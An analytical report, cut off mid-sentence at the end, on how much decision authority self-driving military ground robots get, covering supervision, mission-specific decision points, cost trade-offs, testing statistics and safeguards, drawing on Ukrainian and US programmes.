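Frequent false alarms can teach people to ignore alerts, which Barnes and colleagues' 2013 review calls the cry-wolf effect. The review notes that earlier research had found false alarms more damaging than missed events. *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control* describes an Army simulation in which people managed four ground robots with an aid that was 60% or 90% reliable and prone either to false alarms or to misses. Contrary to the earlier research, people scanned for targets better when the aid was prone to false alarms than when it was prone to misses.

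The review's explanation is that operators could check an alert with a glance at the map, while those whose aid missed things had to keep watching the map and look away from the search for targets. Fourteen false alarms an hour take up 70 seconds if each takes 5 seconds to dismiss, but 14 minutes if the operator has to spend a minute moving a camera around each time. A sensitive detector is therefore practical only if the army also makes its alerts quick to check.

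### Time, information and authority to refuse

A decision point protects a vehicle only if the person has the time, information and authority to refuse. At the old timber bridge on the supply route, an operator with three other vehicles halted with drones overhead will be tempted to approve the crossing just to clear the queue. An operator who sees only a flat, dry deck on the screen has no more grounds for refusing than the software had. If the commander overrules every refusal, an operator who knows the bridge is doubtful can only delay the crossing.

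Adding staff or reducing the number of vehicles will solve only the first of these problems. To solve the second, the supervisor needs the engineer's report on the bridge, or somebody to call. For the third, the rules could let a refusal stand until a named superior reverses it on the record, so that whoever wants the ammunition delivered is also responsible for the crossing.

Supervision is nominal when a person has a role in the procedure but could not realistically change the outcome. An inspector can start with the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, which Barnes and colleagues quote in their 2017 report. The directive requires weapon interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, with traceable feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It doesn't cover unarmed vehicles, but their interfaces should meet the same requirements. An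 inspector also has to look at what operators do, because a person can approve everything even when the interface meets these requirements.

| Sign of nominal supervision | How to check |
|---|---|
| Approvals come too quickly | Compare them with the time the picture takes to arrive. If a still picture takes 40 s over a slow link, nobody who answered after 5 s had seen it |
| The log contains no refusals | Compare it with the software's known error rate. If 5% of requests are wrong, the chance that 100 in a row were all sound is 0.6% |
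| Silence counts as approval | Leave a request unanswered and see whether the vehicle moves |
| Refusing is harder than approving | Count the steps for each, and ask operators what happened the last time they refused |
| The operator has lost track | Blank the screen and ask where each vehicle is, as Chen and colleagues did in their experiment |
| The number of vehicles rests on averages | Cut the link to all of them at once during an exercise and time the last answer |

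Any one of these signs can have an innocent explanation. For example, an operator may approve a crossing in 5 s because an engineer has just reported on the bridge by radio. A more direct test is to include wrong requests in an exercise, such as a crossing that the operator's own map marks as closed, and count how many the operator approves. Ten wrong requests are too few to judge one person, since someone who catches 80% of errors will miss four or more out of ten about 12% of the time. If most of a unit's operators approve most of the wrong requests, the fault is probably in their workload, their screens or their orders.

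## Setting the limits for supply, reconnaissance and mine clearing

The same software can drive a vehicle that delivers water, scouts a ridge or tows an explosive charge up to a minefield. But the decisions that need a person differ by job, because a mistake endangers different people in each and would do the most harm at a different point in the drive.

### A supply run on a scanned route

By late October 2026 the Lava Regiment, an uncrewed-systems unit of Ukraine's National Guard, had sent a supply robot along a 20 km route in the Kharkiv sector. According to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026), the robot drove 93% of the way itself and an operator drove the other 1.4 km.

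A separate system had already travelled the route and scanned it with lidar to build a three-dimensional model of the ground. During the run, the robot's cameras detected the road, its edges and any obstacles, and its software controlled the steering. The operator could change the route and set a speed for each section. Andrii Kopach, who commands the regiment's ground-robot battalion, says the system turns the operator from a driver into a dispatcher.

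The operator still has much to do when the vehicle drives itself. InternetUA's *Понад 90% бойового маршруту на ШІ* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kopach, reports that the operator took over in front of dense vegetation. Self-driving lets the operator concentrate on attack drones, mines and ambushes. Mukhina's *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (2026) also describes a crew free to watch for mines and drones.

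That is a sensible limit. A scan records the shape of the road on the day of the scan, and cameras can detect what has fallen across it since. Neither will reveal a buried mine or a drone approaching from behind. The crew may hear about those threats from a neighbouring unit or see them from the air.

Setting a speed for each section of the route means balancing the risk of attack against the risk of an accident. Suppose 5 km of the route is in the open, and each minute there carries a 1% chance that a drone destroys the robot. At 10 km/h, the crossing takes 30 minutes and the chance of losing the robot to a drone is 26%. At 25 km/h, it takes 12 minutes and the chance falls to 11%, but the robot is less able to stop in time for a ditch. Software could do this arithmetic, but a person is more likely to know that drones were over that field this morning.

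The scan also goes out of date. If shelling or digging has a 2% chance of changing any given kilometre each day, there is a 33% chance that some part of a 20 km route has changed after one day, and a 94% chance after a week. (The 2% is invented, but some such rate applies to any road near the front.) The cameras have to catch those changes. The edge of the scanned strip is a natural decision point because beyond it the robot has no model of the ground and may not have permission to be there. Relying on scanned routes also ties the robot to a few roads that the enemy can learn and mine.

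Kopach's battalion hopes that one operator will eventually supervise several vehicles. The neglect-time formula overstates how many are possible here, because it assumes that the operator can ignore a vehicle while it drives itself. At 10 km/h, this robot would have driven itself for 112 minutes and needed 8 minutes of remote driving, so the formula would allow 14 vehicles per operator. But the operator would also have to watch the sky above the robot for the full two hours. Until somebody else does that, or an alert replaces it, the number is much closer to one.

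### How the rest of the Ukrainian fleet works

Runs like this are a tiny part of what Ukraine's ground robots do. Ukrinform's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026) reports 31,398 supply and evacuation missions in October, more than four times the 7,511 that UNITED24 Media lists for January. Bidochko reports that robots handle up to 90% of deliveries in the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment, and that the 3rd Assault Brigade's robots went from carrying 30 tons in January 2025 to 300 tons in January 2026.

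The size of the fleet is less certain. The Strategist's *Better to use (and lose) robots than soldiers* (2026) gives a government target of 50,000 new robots this year, which Ihor Shmyryov of the procurement organisation Brave1 expected Ukraine to meet easily. Orders seem to have lagged behind that target. eWeek's *Ukraine Plans 25,000 Ground Robots as Battlefield Automation Accelerates* reports a plan to contract 25,000 in the first half of the year, but Nexithon Technologies' *Ground Robots Ran 112,000 Missions This Year* (2026), a company blog and not a strong source, put the year's contracts at 22,000 as of late October.

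InternetUA reports that in active sectors these robots usually survive only three or four missions. Robots on quieter routes must last much longer, because at three or four missions each, October's work would have used up between 7,800 and 10,500 robots, about twice as many as even the 50,000 target would supply in a month. A commander who sets limits for a route therefore needs that route's loss rate, not the national one.

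People still do most of the driving, as RAND noted in April. InternetUA reports that software can so far handle an average of only 20–30% of typical routes, because of difficult ground and barriers. If that refers to distance, the operator would drive 14 to 16 km of a typical 20 km run. The Lava Regiment's 93% probably reflects the choice of road as much as the software.

The variety of robots is another obstacle. The Strategist counts about 270 Ukrainian makers and 550 models, with different motors and parts. A limit on speed or sideways tilt that suits one model may be wrong for another. A remote driver can perhaps get used to an unfamiliar robot in an afternoon, but somebody has to retune and retest the software for each model.

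A second self-driving mission suggests that Ukrainian units may want vehicles to drive themselves on long missions. In late August, soldiers of the 429th Achilles Brigade sent out TerMIT robots fitted with AI KIT, a navigation module from the manufacturer TENCORE. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) reports that the route took 17 hours. TENCORE calls it the world's first military operation with AI-controlled ground vehicles, but gives neither the distance nor the number of interventions. On a drive that long, relieving the operator of steering may matter more than any gain in speed.

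Off road, AI KIT looks for a usable path or tracks left by other vehicles. A preset algorithm determines whether the robot can go on and what it does if it can't. The module assesses only an obstacle's size and nature, so it doesn't need to distinguish a fallen tree from a wrecked vehicle.

That is enough for a competence decision but not for a consequence decision. A wreck may have wounded people in it, and someone may have felled the tree to stop the robot near a mine. The robot can plan a way around by itself, but it should send the operator a picture before taking that route. Following other vehicles' tracks has the same weakness. Tracks show that the ground will bear a vehicle, but the enemy can also use them to decide where to put the next mine.

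TENCORE is developing movement without an operator, communications or satellite positioning, which it says it still lacks for most of the missions customers have requested. TerMIT can already unload cargo automatically, but no customer has asked for it to do so when out of contact. Customers may simply not have thought of it. The lack of requests would also fit units being happy to delegate the driving but wanting a person to confirm who is at the destination before the ammunition is unloaded.

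Getting a quick answer from that person depends on who has the authority to give it. Officers of Ukraine's Third Army Corps told Bidochko's sources that robots let junior officers decide how to carry out a commander's intent, using a shared live picture instead of sending requests up and down the hierarchy. This makes decisions faster, but the officer who approves a risky crossing may also be the one waiting for the cargo.

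Evacuation needs tighter limits than supply. The Lava Regiment plans to try its software on evacuation next, but people currently supervise these trips closely. Kyiv Post describes a brigade in which an aerial drone always checks the route ahead of the robot, often with attack drones overhead and sometimes with a second robot carrying jammers. A trip typically takes about three hours, and the drone's crew can report a new crater or an ambush before the robot reaches it, so a person can change the route. With a casualty on board, the software should keep to the path the drone has just checked and ask a person before taking any detour, even one it could take without asking when carrying water.

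### Convoys behind a crewed truck

In a convoy of follower trucks, like those the US Army began to equip in 2017, a person drives the first vehicle and so chooses the route for every truck behind it.

The lead driver's judgement of the road is slightly out of date by the time the trucks behind arrive. Suppose five followers drive 50 m apart at 40 km/h. The last one passes the same spot about 22 seconds after the leader. A street that was empty when the driver looked at it may have a child in it by then, so every follower has to be able to stop by itself. With a 0.3 s reaction time and firm braking, stopping takes about 19 m.

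When a follower truck stops, no truck in the convoy should decide alone what to do next. If the leader drives on for a minute, the gap grows by 670 m. The stopped truck could race to catch up, follow the trail unaccompanied or wait. Catching up is reasonable over a short gap on an empty road. Beyond a distance set before departure, the truck is no longer following anybody, and what the lead driver saw of the road is becoming out of date. The truck should then stay where it is while the lead driver decides whether to wait or come back.

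A person should decide whether to cross a bridge, even when the lead truck has just crossed it safely. A weak deck that holds the first truck may still fail under the sixth heavy load, and an enemy can set a mine to let the first few vehicles pass. If a mine or a drone hits the lead truck, the followers lose their driver and should stop unless somebody in a second crewed vehicle can take over.

A convoy and a Ukrainian supply robot suit different parts of the same journey. According to Bidochko, large trucks in Ukraine carry loads to distribution points in the rear, then pickups, all-terrain vehicles and finally soldiers on foot take them forward. Robots replace the last of these stages. RAND notes that the enemy can see and hit almost anything that moves within 20 km of the front, and a convoy would still put at least one driver in that area.

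### Scouting ahead of the force

In November 2025, soldiers of the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment used self-driving buggies from the RACER programme while playing the enemy in a live exercise at the National Training Center in California. DARPA reports that they fitted the buggies with surveillance equipment and gave them long-range reconnaissance tasks that the regiment had never been able to hand to a machine. Stuart Young, who ran the programme, says robots can take over from human scouts who would otherwise go "12 or 15 km into enemy territory".

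That figure is the distance scouts would cover. DARPA doesn't say how far the robots themselves drove in the exercise or how often soldiers had to step in. It also doesn't explain what a vehicle did when it met an opponent, whether it could tell a soldier from a civilian, or who decided what to do next. One sergeant calls the system "great" and says it works very well for what the unit needs, but doesn't address these questions.

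A scouting vehicle needs more freedom to choose its route than a supply vehicle does. It goes to ground that nobody on its side has seen lately, so there may be no scan and no useful list of approved tracks. The software can choose a route within a corridor drawn on the map. At the 16 km/h that RACER averaged in 2023, a 15 km trip takes 56 minutes. No one will be nearby to free a stuck vehicle, so the commander has to accept that some won't come back.

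Crests within the corridor need particular care because a vehicle that drives over one may expose itself to everyone on the far side. Suppose the route has ten crests and approving each takes a minute, with 40 seconds for a still picture to arrive over a slow link and 20 for the operator to look at it. Approving all ten adds 10 minutes. If a planner marks for approval only the three that overlook likely enemy positions, the delay falls to 3 minutes, and the operator has a reason to look closely each time. The vehicle can cross the other seven on its own, with an instruction to halt if it detects anything.

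A reconnaissance vehicle is sent to find the enemy, and it has to survive long enough to report what it finds. A position and a word such as "vehicle" might take 1 kilobit, which a link of 10 kilobits per second carries in a tenth of a second. The picture takes 40 seconds. The vehicle should therefore send the position first, back out of sight along its own tracks and send the picture from there. It should not need permission for any of this, because waiting for a reply would leave it in view.

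A person does need to decide what the vehicle does next. The operator might keep it hidden to watch, send it round, bring it home or ask for artillery, which is an engagement decision. Each choice depends on information the vehicle doesn't have. If the commander plans to attack through that valley tomorrow, a second look may not be worth the risk of showing the enemy that the valley is of interest. The vehicle should also retrace its route if it loses contact, because without a link it can't send back what it finds.

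Civilians raise a similar question with more at stake. If a shepherd walked into a gully where human scouts were waiting, they would have to decide whether to hide, leave or carry on, and they could talk to the shepherd. A robot can respond safely at first with a crude rule: stop for any person, keep away from them and ask the operator. It doesn't have to classify the shepherd as a civilian, a soldier or a wounded soldier, which cameras do poorly. The operator then decides whether the mission can continue now that someone has seen the vehicle.

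The rule lets anyone stop the scout by standing in front of it. That weakness is acceptable for an unarmed vehicle whose job is to look, and the scout can usually get out of reach by backing away. Removing the weakness would mean letting the vehicle drive at people, which no reconnaissance report justifies.

### Opening a lane through a minefield

Clearing mines under fire involves a short drive and a very large explosion. In the method the US Army has been automating, a rocket pulls a long line of explosives across the minefield, and the explosives then detonate to open a lane.

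In October 2025, the 36th Engineer Brigade held a demonstration at Fort Hood in which RACER's 12-ton tracked vehicle towed an M58 mine-clearing line charge on a trailer. The vehicle had never towed that trailer before. In *DARPA unmanned vehicle undergoes first integration with US Army MICLIC*, Roaten describes watching a rehearsal in which Corporal Lameka Bird directed the vehicle back to its base. An operator can give the vehicle waypoints or steer it with a game controller.

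Bird said contractors took about an hour to teach her the basics. She was already qualified to drive the Army's crewed breaching vehicle, so she only had to learn new controls. Engineers also had to adjust the vehicle's control settings so that it wouldn't flip the trailer. Those settings are limits, just as boundaries on a map are, and they apply to only one load.

The Fort Bragg trials, Project Sandhills 2.0, ran from 17 to 28 August 2026 with cheaper equipment, including pickup trucks converted to drive themselves. *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today’s Battlefield* (Allums, 2026) describes how soldiers built digital routes and sent the trucks to make the breach. One charge was a hose filled with explosive slurry. On another lane, a vehicle supported the breach with a rocket-assisted line charge while a turret on a truck shot down drones within seconds.

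| Step | Fort Hood, October 2025 | Fort Bragg, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Set the route | Soldier | Soldiers |
| Drive it | Software between waypoints, or a soldier by hand controller | Software |
| Authorise the line charge | Not reported | Not reported |
| Fire the line charge | Not reported | Not reported |
| Shoot at drones | Not reported | Turret tracks them, a person authorises the shot |

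The public accounts show that soldiers planned the movement and software did much of the driving, but not who authorised the charge at either place. Oliverio (2026), in *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight*, takes the turret as a sign that people stay in charge of critical decisions, but it is evidence only about the turret. A person very probably authorised the charges too, but this is an inference from the fact that armies don't normally let partly tested software set off explosives next to their own engineers.

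Directive 3000.09 may not settle whether a person must authorise a line charge, because it excludes unguided munitions, and a line charge, which flies wherever its rocket pulls it, probably counts as one. An army that wants a person to authorise the charge should therefore write that requirement into its own breaching procedure.

Driving accuracy matters more here than on a supply run. Suppose the charge opens a lane 100 m long and 8 m wide. If the vehicle points 5 degrees off the intended line when it fires, the far end of the lane will be almost 9 m from where the next vehicle expects it, and the ground at the expected spot will still be mined. The software can measure position and heading better than an operator can judge them from a screen, so it should check both and block firing outside set tolerances, even if the operator gives the command to fire.

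A person has to decide whether to fire because the vehicle has only one charge, firing can't be undone, and the software can't detect what else has changed. Engineers may have crawled forward, or the assault may be running ten minutes late, in which case an early explosion would show the enemy where the attack is coming.

A mine-clearing vehicle may have little time to wait for permission to fire its charge, though. If sitting in front of a defended minefield carries a 10% chance of destruction each minute, a three-minute wait means a 27% chance of losing the vehicle and its charge. A 15-second wait cuts that to under 3%. The commander can achieve most of that reduction in risk by giving conditional permission while the vehicle is still under cover. The permission is limited to a box on the map, a heading and a period of about ten minutes. The operator then checks the picture and fires. If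 any condition is no longer met, the permission lapses and the vehicle withdraws.

Sending soldiers through the lane is a separate decision. The explosion may have left mines behind, so an aerial drone should inspect the lane first, and a cheap robot should then drive through ahead of any crewed vehicle. The robot can enter without anyone's approval, but a person must approve sending in the crewed vehicle.

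Ukraine has mostly used remote control for supply, reconnaissance and mine clearing. *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in an assault near Lyptsi in December 2024, dozens of ground robots carried out surveillance, cleared mines and fired machine guns, all with human operators. The Lava Regiment's parent corps has since converted an American M113 armoured carrier for mine clearing and supply, with cameras that send the operator live video. A vehicle moving at 5 km/h travels only 2 m during a 1.5 s delay in remote control, so automated driving would add little speed. The better reasons to automate the approach are to cope with jamming and to keep the operator out of sight of the minefield.

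### The three missions side by side

In the table below, the supply column is close to what the Lava Regiment reports. Much of the reconnaissance and mine-clearing columns is a proposal, because the American accounts leave out the rules for contact with the enemy and for the mine-clearing charge.

| Layer | Supply | Reconnaissance | Mine clearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | Officer sends the load and confirms who holds the position before unloading | Commander sets the area to search, and a person decides what to do after any contact | Commander picks the place and time and authorises the charge |
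| Route | Person chooses among scanned routes before departure | Software chooses within a corridor, and a person approves marked crests | Person draws the route to a firing position |
| Path | Software on the scanned road, person in dense vegetation or near suspected mines | Software, which halts or backs away from people | Software up to the firing position, where it checks its heading and the operator checks the picture |
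| Control | Software, within speeds the operator sets for each section | Software | Software, with settings tuned for the trailer |

Software handles control in all three columns. The columns differ most in the route layer, because people know more about the ground beforehand in some missions than in others. A supply planner has a scan and a breach commander has usually studied the minefield, so both can fix the route in advance. A reconnaissance commander usually can't, because the scout is sent to find out what the ground is like.

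### Why the price of the vehicle matters

Ukraine's robots are cheap for military vehicles. Inside Unmanned Systems' *War of the Robots* gave the price of one model as $35,000 in 2024. Robot Today's *FUTURE WARFARE* puts the US Army's cancelled Robotic Combat Vehicle at $3 million, about 86 times as much.

Suppose asking a person at a difficult crossing cuts the chance of losing the vehicle from 5% to 2%. That saves an average of $1,050 on the cheap robot and $90,000 on the costly one. Waiting four minutes under cover, at a 0.1% risk of loss per minute, reduces those savings by $140 and $12,000, to $910 and $78,000. If the delay and the operator's attention are worth $2,000 to the army, the cheap robot should cross without asking and the costly one should ask.

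When a vehicle is in the open, its price doesn't affect whether it should wait for a person to decide. At a 1% risk of loss per minute, a four-minute wait loses an expected 4% of the vehicle's value to save 3%, so waiting is the worse choice whether the vehicle is worth $35,000 or $3 million. Price matters only when there are other drawbacks, such as thirsty soldiers or a busy operator, that don't grow with it.

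Self-navigation is also harder to justify on cheap robots that don't last long. A $35,000 robot that survives three and a half missions costs $10,000 a mission. If a navigation module adds $10,000 to the price (a guess), the robot has to survive four and a half missions to keep the cost per mission the same. On a vehicle that lasts 200 missions, the same module adds only $50 a mission. This may be one reason the army with the most ground robots still drives most of them by hand, although a shortage of trained operators is a reason to automate more. The Strategist reports that not every brigade can spare soldiers for the few months that training may take.

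An army can choose to be careless with its own robots, but their low price doesn't justify less care for anyone else, since a cheap truck injures a pedestrian as badly as an expensive one. The decision points for people, boundaries, weapons and a casualty on board should therefore stay the same across the fleet. For an expendable robot, a commander can relax only the halts that exist solely to protect the robot.

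Even the loss of an empty robot can lead to a decision about whether to use force. The U.S. Army's *Let's Make Innovative Ideas* calls a destroyed supply robot "a relatively inexpensive loss" and suggests using its location as a reference point for later fire. That may work against soldiers who come to strip it for parts. Villagers may come for parts too, so whoever fires at the wreck has to identify the people around it first.

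### What the United States is buying

American forces have started buying vehicles in both price ranges, mostly prototypes. Defence Blog's *U.S. Army tests Polaris autonomous ground vehicles in Germany* reports that three companies took self-driving versions of commercial off-road vehicles to an Army competition in Germany in March 2026, for supply, reconnaissance and casualty evacuation. Forecast International's *How Ukraine’s Ground Robots Are Rewriting the Rules of War* (2026) describes how soldiers and Marines at the African Lion exercise used two of Overland AI's vehicles for covering fire and for clearing barbed wire.

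The Marine Corps has gone furthest towards regular production. *Marine Corps inks first contract for autonomous ground vehicle production* (Williams, 2026) reports a contract worth nearly $20 million for vehicles that will support air defence. Nexithon Technologies lists six companies chosen in August to build robots for the Army's "Infantry Last Tactical Mile", the same stretch that Ukrainian robots cover, with an assessment in early 2027. It adds that the Pentagon's budget book for fiscal 2027 names no established programme for a ground robot. At October's rate, Ukraine's robots would complete about 90,000 missions in three months, so the Army will be assessing its prototypes against extensive Ukrainian experience.

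The Army is developing breaching vehicles on a similar schedule. Oliverio reports that in July it chose four companies for prototypes that can breach minefields under fire, with autonomous control from beyond the operator's line of sight. The assessment of these prototypes is also due in early 2027. In October the Army set up a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, whose priorities for fielding by fiscal 2028 include breaching, reconnaissance and combat vehicles.

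Some of this closely follows Ukraine's approach. Captain Denny Drummey, the operations officer for the Fort Bragg project, describes its converted pickups and drones as low-cost systems that the Army can risk and replace. But as Croxton observed, many American vehicles are more complicated than Ukraine's, which makes them harder to treat as expendable. A unit that receives six of them for a year will tend to add halts to protect them, and its operators will then spend their time approving river crossings. Buying more vehicles, and cheaper ones, would remove many of those halts without any improvement in the software.

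## Testing the limits and changing them after fielding

If a robot is cheap enough to lose, an army needs no tests to remove the halts that protect only the robot. Before handing over any other decision, the army needs evidence that the vehicle not only drives well but also stops and refers decisions to a person when it should, and obeys its control measures.

Buyers often test for something other than these limits. *U.S. military gearing up for unmanned ground vehicle demo* (Harper, 2026) describes GroundBreaker 1, a Pentagon demonstration planned for October at Camp Grafton, North Dakota. Service members would operate the robots in the field and comment on their usability and effectiveness, and makers whose robots showed "high tactical value and technical maturity" might be asked to propose a prototype. This is a reasonable way to choose what to buy, but soldiers can use a robot for a week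 and like it without seeing how it responds to a person lying in the grass.

### What the vehicle has to show

| The vehicle must | How to test it | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Drive well enough | Long runs on ground like the mission's | Kilometres and interventions |
| Stop when it should | Dummies, wire and ditches on the route | Hazards met and hazards missed |
| Ask when it should | Blocked tracks, and bridges of unknown strength | Missing requests and needless ones |
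| Obey its control measures | Boundaries drawn across the easiest path, with satellite positioning off for some runs | Crossings without approval |

Distance is a poor measure for the last three rows, because most kilometres contain nothing to stop for or ask about. To show with 95% confidence that a vehicle misses fewer than 1 in 100 people, testers need it to stop for 299 in a row (0.99²⁹⁹ is about 5%). If it meets someone once every 100 km in ordinary driving, it would have to drive about 30,000 km to meet 299. With dummies and five minutes per attempt, the test takes about 25 hours. However, stopping for 299 upright dummies in daylight is weak evidence that the vehicle would stop for a child at night, and testing six such conditions separately takes almost 1,800 attempts.

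Engineers can more easily prove that control measures work if they keep the check separate from the learned software. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), which sets out recommended practice for armed and unarmed systems, calls this a "deterministic checkpoint". A person or a simple program reviews what the driving software plans to do before the vehicle does it. A program that only checks whether a path crosses a boundary gives the same result every time for the same input, so engineers can verify it directly. It will still fail if the vehicle's position estimate is wrong, so some test runs need satellite positioning switched off.

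### How much driving proof takes

If a vehicle averages λ interventions per kilometre, the chance of none in N kilometres is e^(−λN). At one per 100 km, the chance of driving 300 km without one is 5%. A 300 km test without an intervention therefore shows, at 95% confidence, that the true rate is no higher than one per 100 km. At that rate, the chance of at least one intervention on a 15 km mission is 1 − e^(−0.15), or 14%.

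The 14% is the upper bound from the test, and the vehicle may be far better. Lowering that bound to less than 1% per mission means showing that the vehicle needs fewer than one intervention per 1,490 km, approximately. To show this, it would have to drive about 4,500 km without an intervention. At the 16 km/h that RACER averaged in its 2023 experiment, which covered 396 km in total, that would take about 280 hours.

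Any intervention during the test raises the distance required:

| Interventions during the test | Distance needed to show less than 1% per 15 km mission |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4,500 km |
| 1 | 7,100 km |
| 2 | 9,400 km |
| 5 | 15,700 km |

Testers have to choose the row before they start. If they reset the counter after every intervention, even a poor vehicle will eventually drive 4,500 km without one. Requiring zero interventions can also fail good vehicles. A vehicle that needs help every 4,500 km on average is three times better than the requirement, yet has only a 37% chance of passing. A test that allows two interventions in 9,400 km would pass the same vehicle about 65% of the time.

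Short tests prove very little about whether a vehicle is reliable or unreliable. The University of Washington vehicle had one intervention in about 7 km, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one per 1.5 km to one per 140 km (a 90% range).

Armies can drive these distances. Defence Blog's *Lockheed Martin autonomous driving system tops 55,000 miles in extended Army testing* reports that soldiers and company staff tested an earlier kit for Army trucks over that distance, about 89,000 km, in several months at two bases. The figure comes from the manufacturer and means little without the number of interventions. The kit could also assist a human driver, so a person may have been at the wheel for some of those miles.

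Even a 1% chance of intervention per mission would mean about 310 interventions a month in a fleet running as many supply and evacuation missions as Ukraine did in October, about 31,000. Testers should set a separate limit for each kind of event, because 310 stalls in woods held by friendly forces might be acceptable, but 310 collisions with people would be intolerable.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down in war

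These calculations assume that interventions are independent and occur at a steady rate, and that the test ground is like the real ground. Driving a 15 km loop 300 times gives 4,500 km, but if the loop has no wire fence, no number of laps will show how the vehicle responds to one. Using ten vehicles doesn't help, because they share software and blind spots.

The intervention rate also changes with the ground. Suppose a vehicle needs help once every 5,000 km on dry tracks and once every 50 km in mud. Its chance of needing help on a 15 km mission is 0.3% on dry tracks and 26% in mud, and a test in a dry summer would measure only the first figure. The Army's plan to try supply robots for Arctic conditions, which Peck describes, is sensible for the same reason.

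An enemy can deliberately raise a vehicle's failure rate. If enemy soldiers discover that a sheet hung across a track stops the vehicle, a rare failure can become one that happens on every mission. Driving on an empty range can't predict that. Supply robots therefore need the same testing against adaptive opponents that Directive 3000.09 requires for weapons.

Results from real missions, by contrast, come from the right terrain but omit some failures, because a robot that bogs down in view of the enemy may never bring back its log. Suppose 300 missions produce no recorded interventions, but 30 of the robots never returned. The record alone suggests a rate below 1% per mission. If bad driving caused three of those losses, the evidence supports only the claim that the rate is below about 2.6%.

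Handovers between people and software cause failures that testing the software alone won't find. *Adapting U.S. Army Acquisition to Ensure the Reliability and Safety* (2023), a report from the Army's analysis centre at Aberdeen Proving Ground, describes autonomous vehicles as a complex combination of human, machine and autonomous controllers, and says limited testing makes them harder to adopt. A unit that plans to take over a vehicle by remote control in dense vegetation should therefore practise the takeover there, with the link it will actually have.

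### Safeguards for trials and early service

A safety observer followed every robotic vehicle at the 2022 Fort Hood trial, according to Defense News' *Stop following me! Army seeks safe path to truly autonomous vehicles*. Lieutenant Colonel Chris Orlowski, who managed the Army office responsible for the robots, said, "We need to move away from that." His objection is reasonable, because nobody can follow a supply robot to the front. But removing the observer safely requires much more driving than most trials include.

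Military Times' *Robot truck convoys* (2021) reports that one crewed truck typically led nine follower trucks, with soldiers also nearby to guard them and sort out problems.

Trials also need an emergency stop that works even when the driving software fails. The Department of Defense guide recommends keeping the abort function apart from the AI software, possibly with its own command channel, so that one fault can't disable both. It suggests requiring two actions in a fixed order to prevent accidental stops, and putting the switch in the same place on every type of vehicle. The second action delays the stop, and if it takes half a second, a vehicle at 40 km/h travels another 5.6 m.

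A stop command sent by radio can fail if the link drops. In a trial, the vehicle should therefore brake whenever it loses the signal from the stop switch. Before fielding, the army has to replace this setting with a lost-link behaviour that suits the mission.

Minimum distances and speed caps protect people if the observer reacts slowly. If 2 seconds pass between a fault and the brakes coming on, a vehicle at 40 km/h needs 38 m to stop on firm ground, and one at 10 km/h needs 6.5 m. Troops should stay much farther from the vehicle's path than these stopping distances, because the brakes may be what has failed. A speed cap also limits what the trial can prove, because a vehicle that detects ditches in time at 10 km/h may drive into them at 40 km/h.

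Stopping isn't always safe either. The guide defines a safe state as one with acceptable risk for the situation. It gives the example of an uncrewed boat that went into its preset safe state when its steering cable snapped, and spun in circles until it ran out of fuel. A remote shut-off switch could have stopped it sooner. The guide also advises treating any uncrewed vehicle as unsafe until its state has been verified, including after it has been out of sight or contact. Soldiers meeting a supply robot should therefore stand clear until they know its motors are off.

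Permissions can grow in stages. The guide recommends limits on how long a self-driving function runs, where it runs and how much control it has over the vehicle. For a supply robot, the stages might be:

| Stage | Conditions | Safeguards | Distance without intervention before the next stage | Chance of an intervention per 15 km that this leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Closed range, empty, 10 km/h | Chase vehicle and emergency stop | 300 km | 14% |
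| 2 | Training area, loaded, normal speed | Observer, and no troops near the route | 1,500 km | 3% |
| 3 | Scanned routes in the rear | One operator watching one vehicle | 4,500 km | 1% |
| 4 | Routes near the front | Decision points and lost-link behaviour | None, but regular review | Depends on the record so far |

The distance count restarts at zero at each stage because the conditions have changed. The distances are a proposal, and an army at war may accept shorter ones for a robot with no one aboard on an empty road.

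Software can make it easy to switch individual functions on and off after fielding, which the guide calls flexible autonomy. People can then extend permissions as supporting evidence builds up and withdraw them quickly if new evidence is unfavourable. But functions interact. In one of the guide's examples, removing a drone's remote-control function also removes the check on all its incoming messages, so a corrupted message gets through and the drone fails. The guide tells programme offices to assess the safety functions for every combination. Six switchable functions give 64 combinations, and ten give 1,024. It is more practical to test four or five fixed sets of permissions and let operators choose only among those.

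### Failures on record

The Uran-9's trial in Syria is one of the better documented failures of a military ground robot. Besides losing its link, the vehicle had trouble with its suspension and running gear. Its cannon fired late or not at all, and it could fire only when standing still. Bendett notes that an earlier Russian test video had shown the vehicle firing its machine guns on the move but its cannon only when stationary. The test range was a large field with few obstacles, unlike a Syrian town. A reviewer could have asked why the cannon never fired on the move, or what would happen to the radio link among houses, so a test report should list what the testers did not try.

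(Anisimov, the researcher who disclosed the faults, also thought such machines would be unable to fight effectively for another 10 to 15 years. The Ukrainian robot assault near Lyptsi came less than seven years later, so that forecast looks too gloomy, at least for remotely driven robots.)

The Pentagon guide describes a ground vehicle that loses contact, keeps rolling down a slope and hits people or other vehicles. It gives no date or place, so this is a hazard to design against, not an accident report. For real accidents, the guide refers programme offices to the records of the services' safety centres, and calls for those offices to help investigate the two most serious classes of mishap.

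Those classes depend partly on the cost of the damage, so the loss of a $35,000 robot that drives itself into a river may fall below them. The same fault could drown a casualty on the next run. An army with cheap robots should consider what could have happened, as well as what it lost, when it decides which accidents to investigate.

### Retraining in a day

Adapting self-driving software to new terrain used to take weeks of retraining, but Stuart Young says in DARPA's closing announcement on RACER that it now takes a day. A unit that moves from desert to snow would benefit a great deal. But the day covers only the retraining, and DARPA's account doesn't describe any re-testing or name anyone who has to approve the new version.

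Under the Pentagon guide, if a machine's learned behaviour changes after testing, the earlier validation no longer holds, and the new behaviour must not affect safety functions until somebody has validated it. In the meantime the vehicle may store what it has learned, and its operator should be able to turn learning off.

Driving 4,500 km again would take one vehicle 28 days at 10 hours a day, and ten vehicles about three days. Testing therefore takes longer than retraining, even with a whole fleet available. Fortunately, a new terrain network doesn't invalidate every earlier result:

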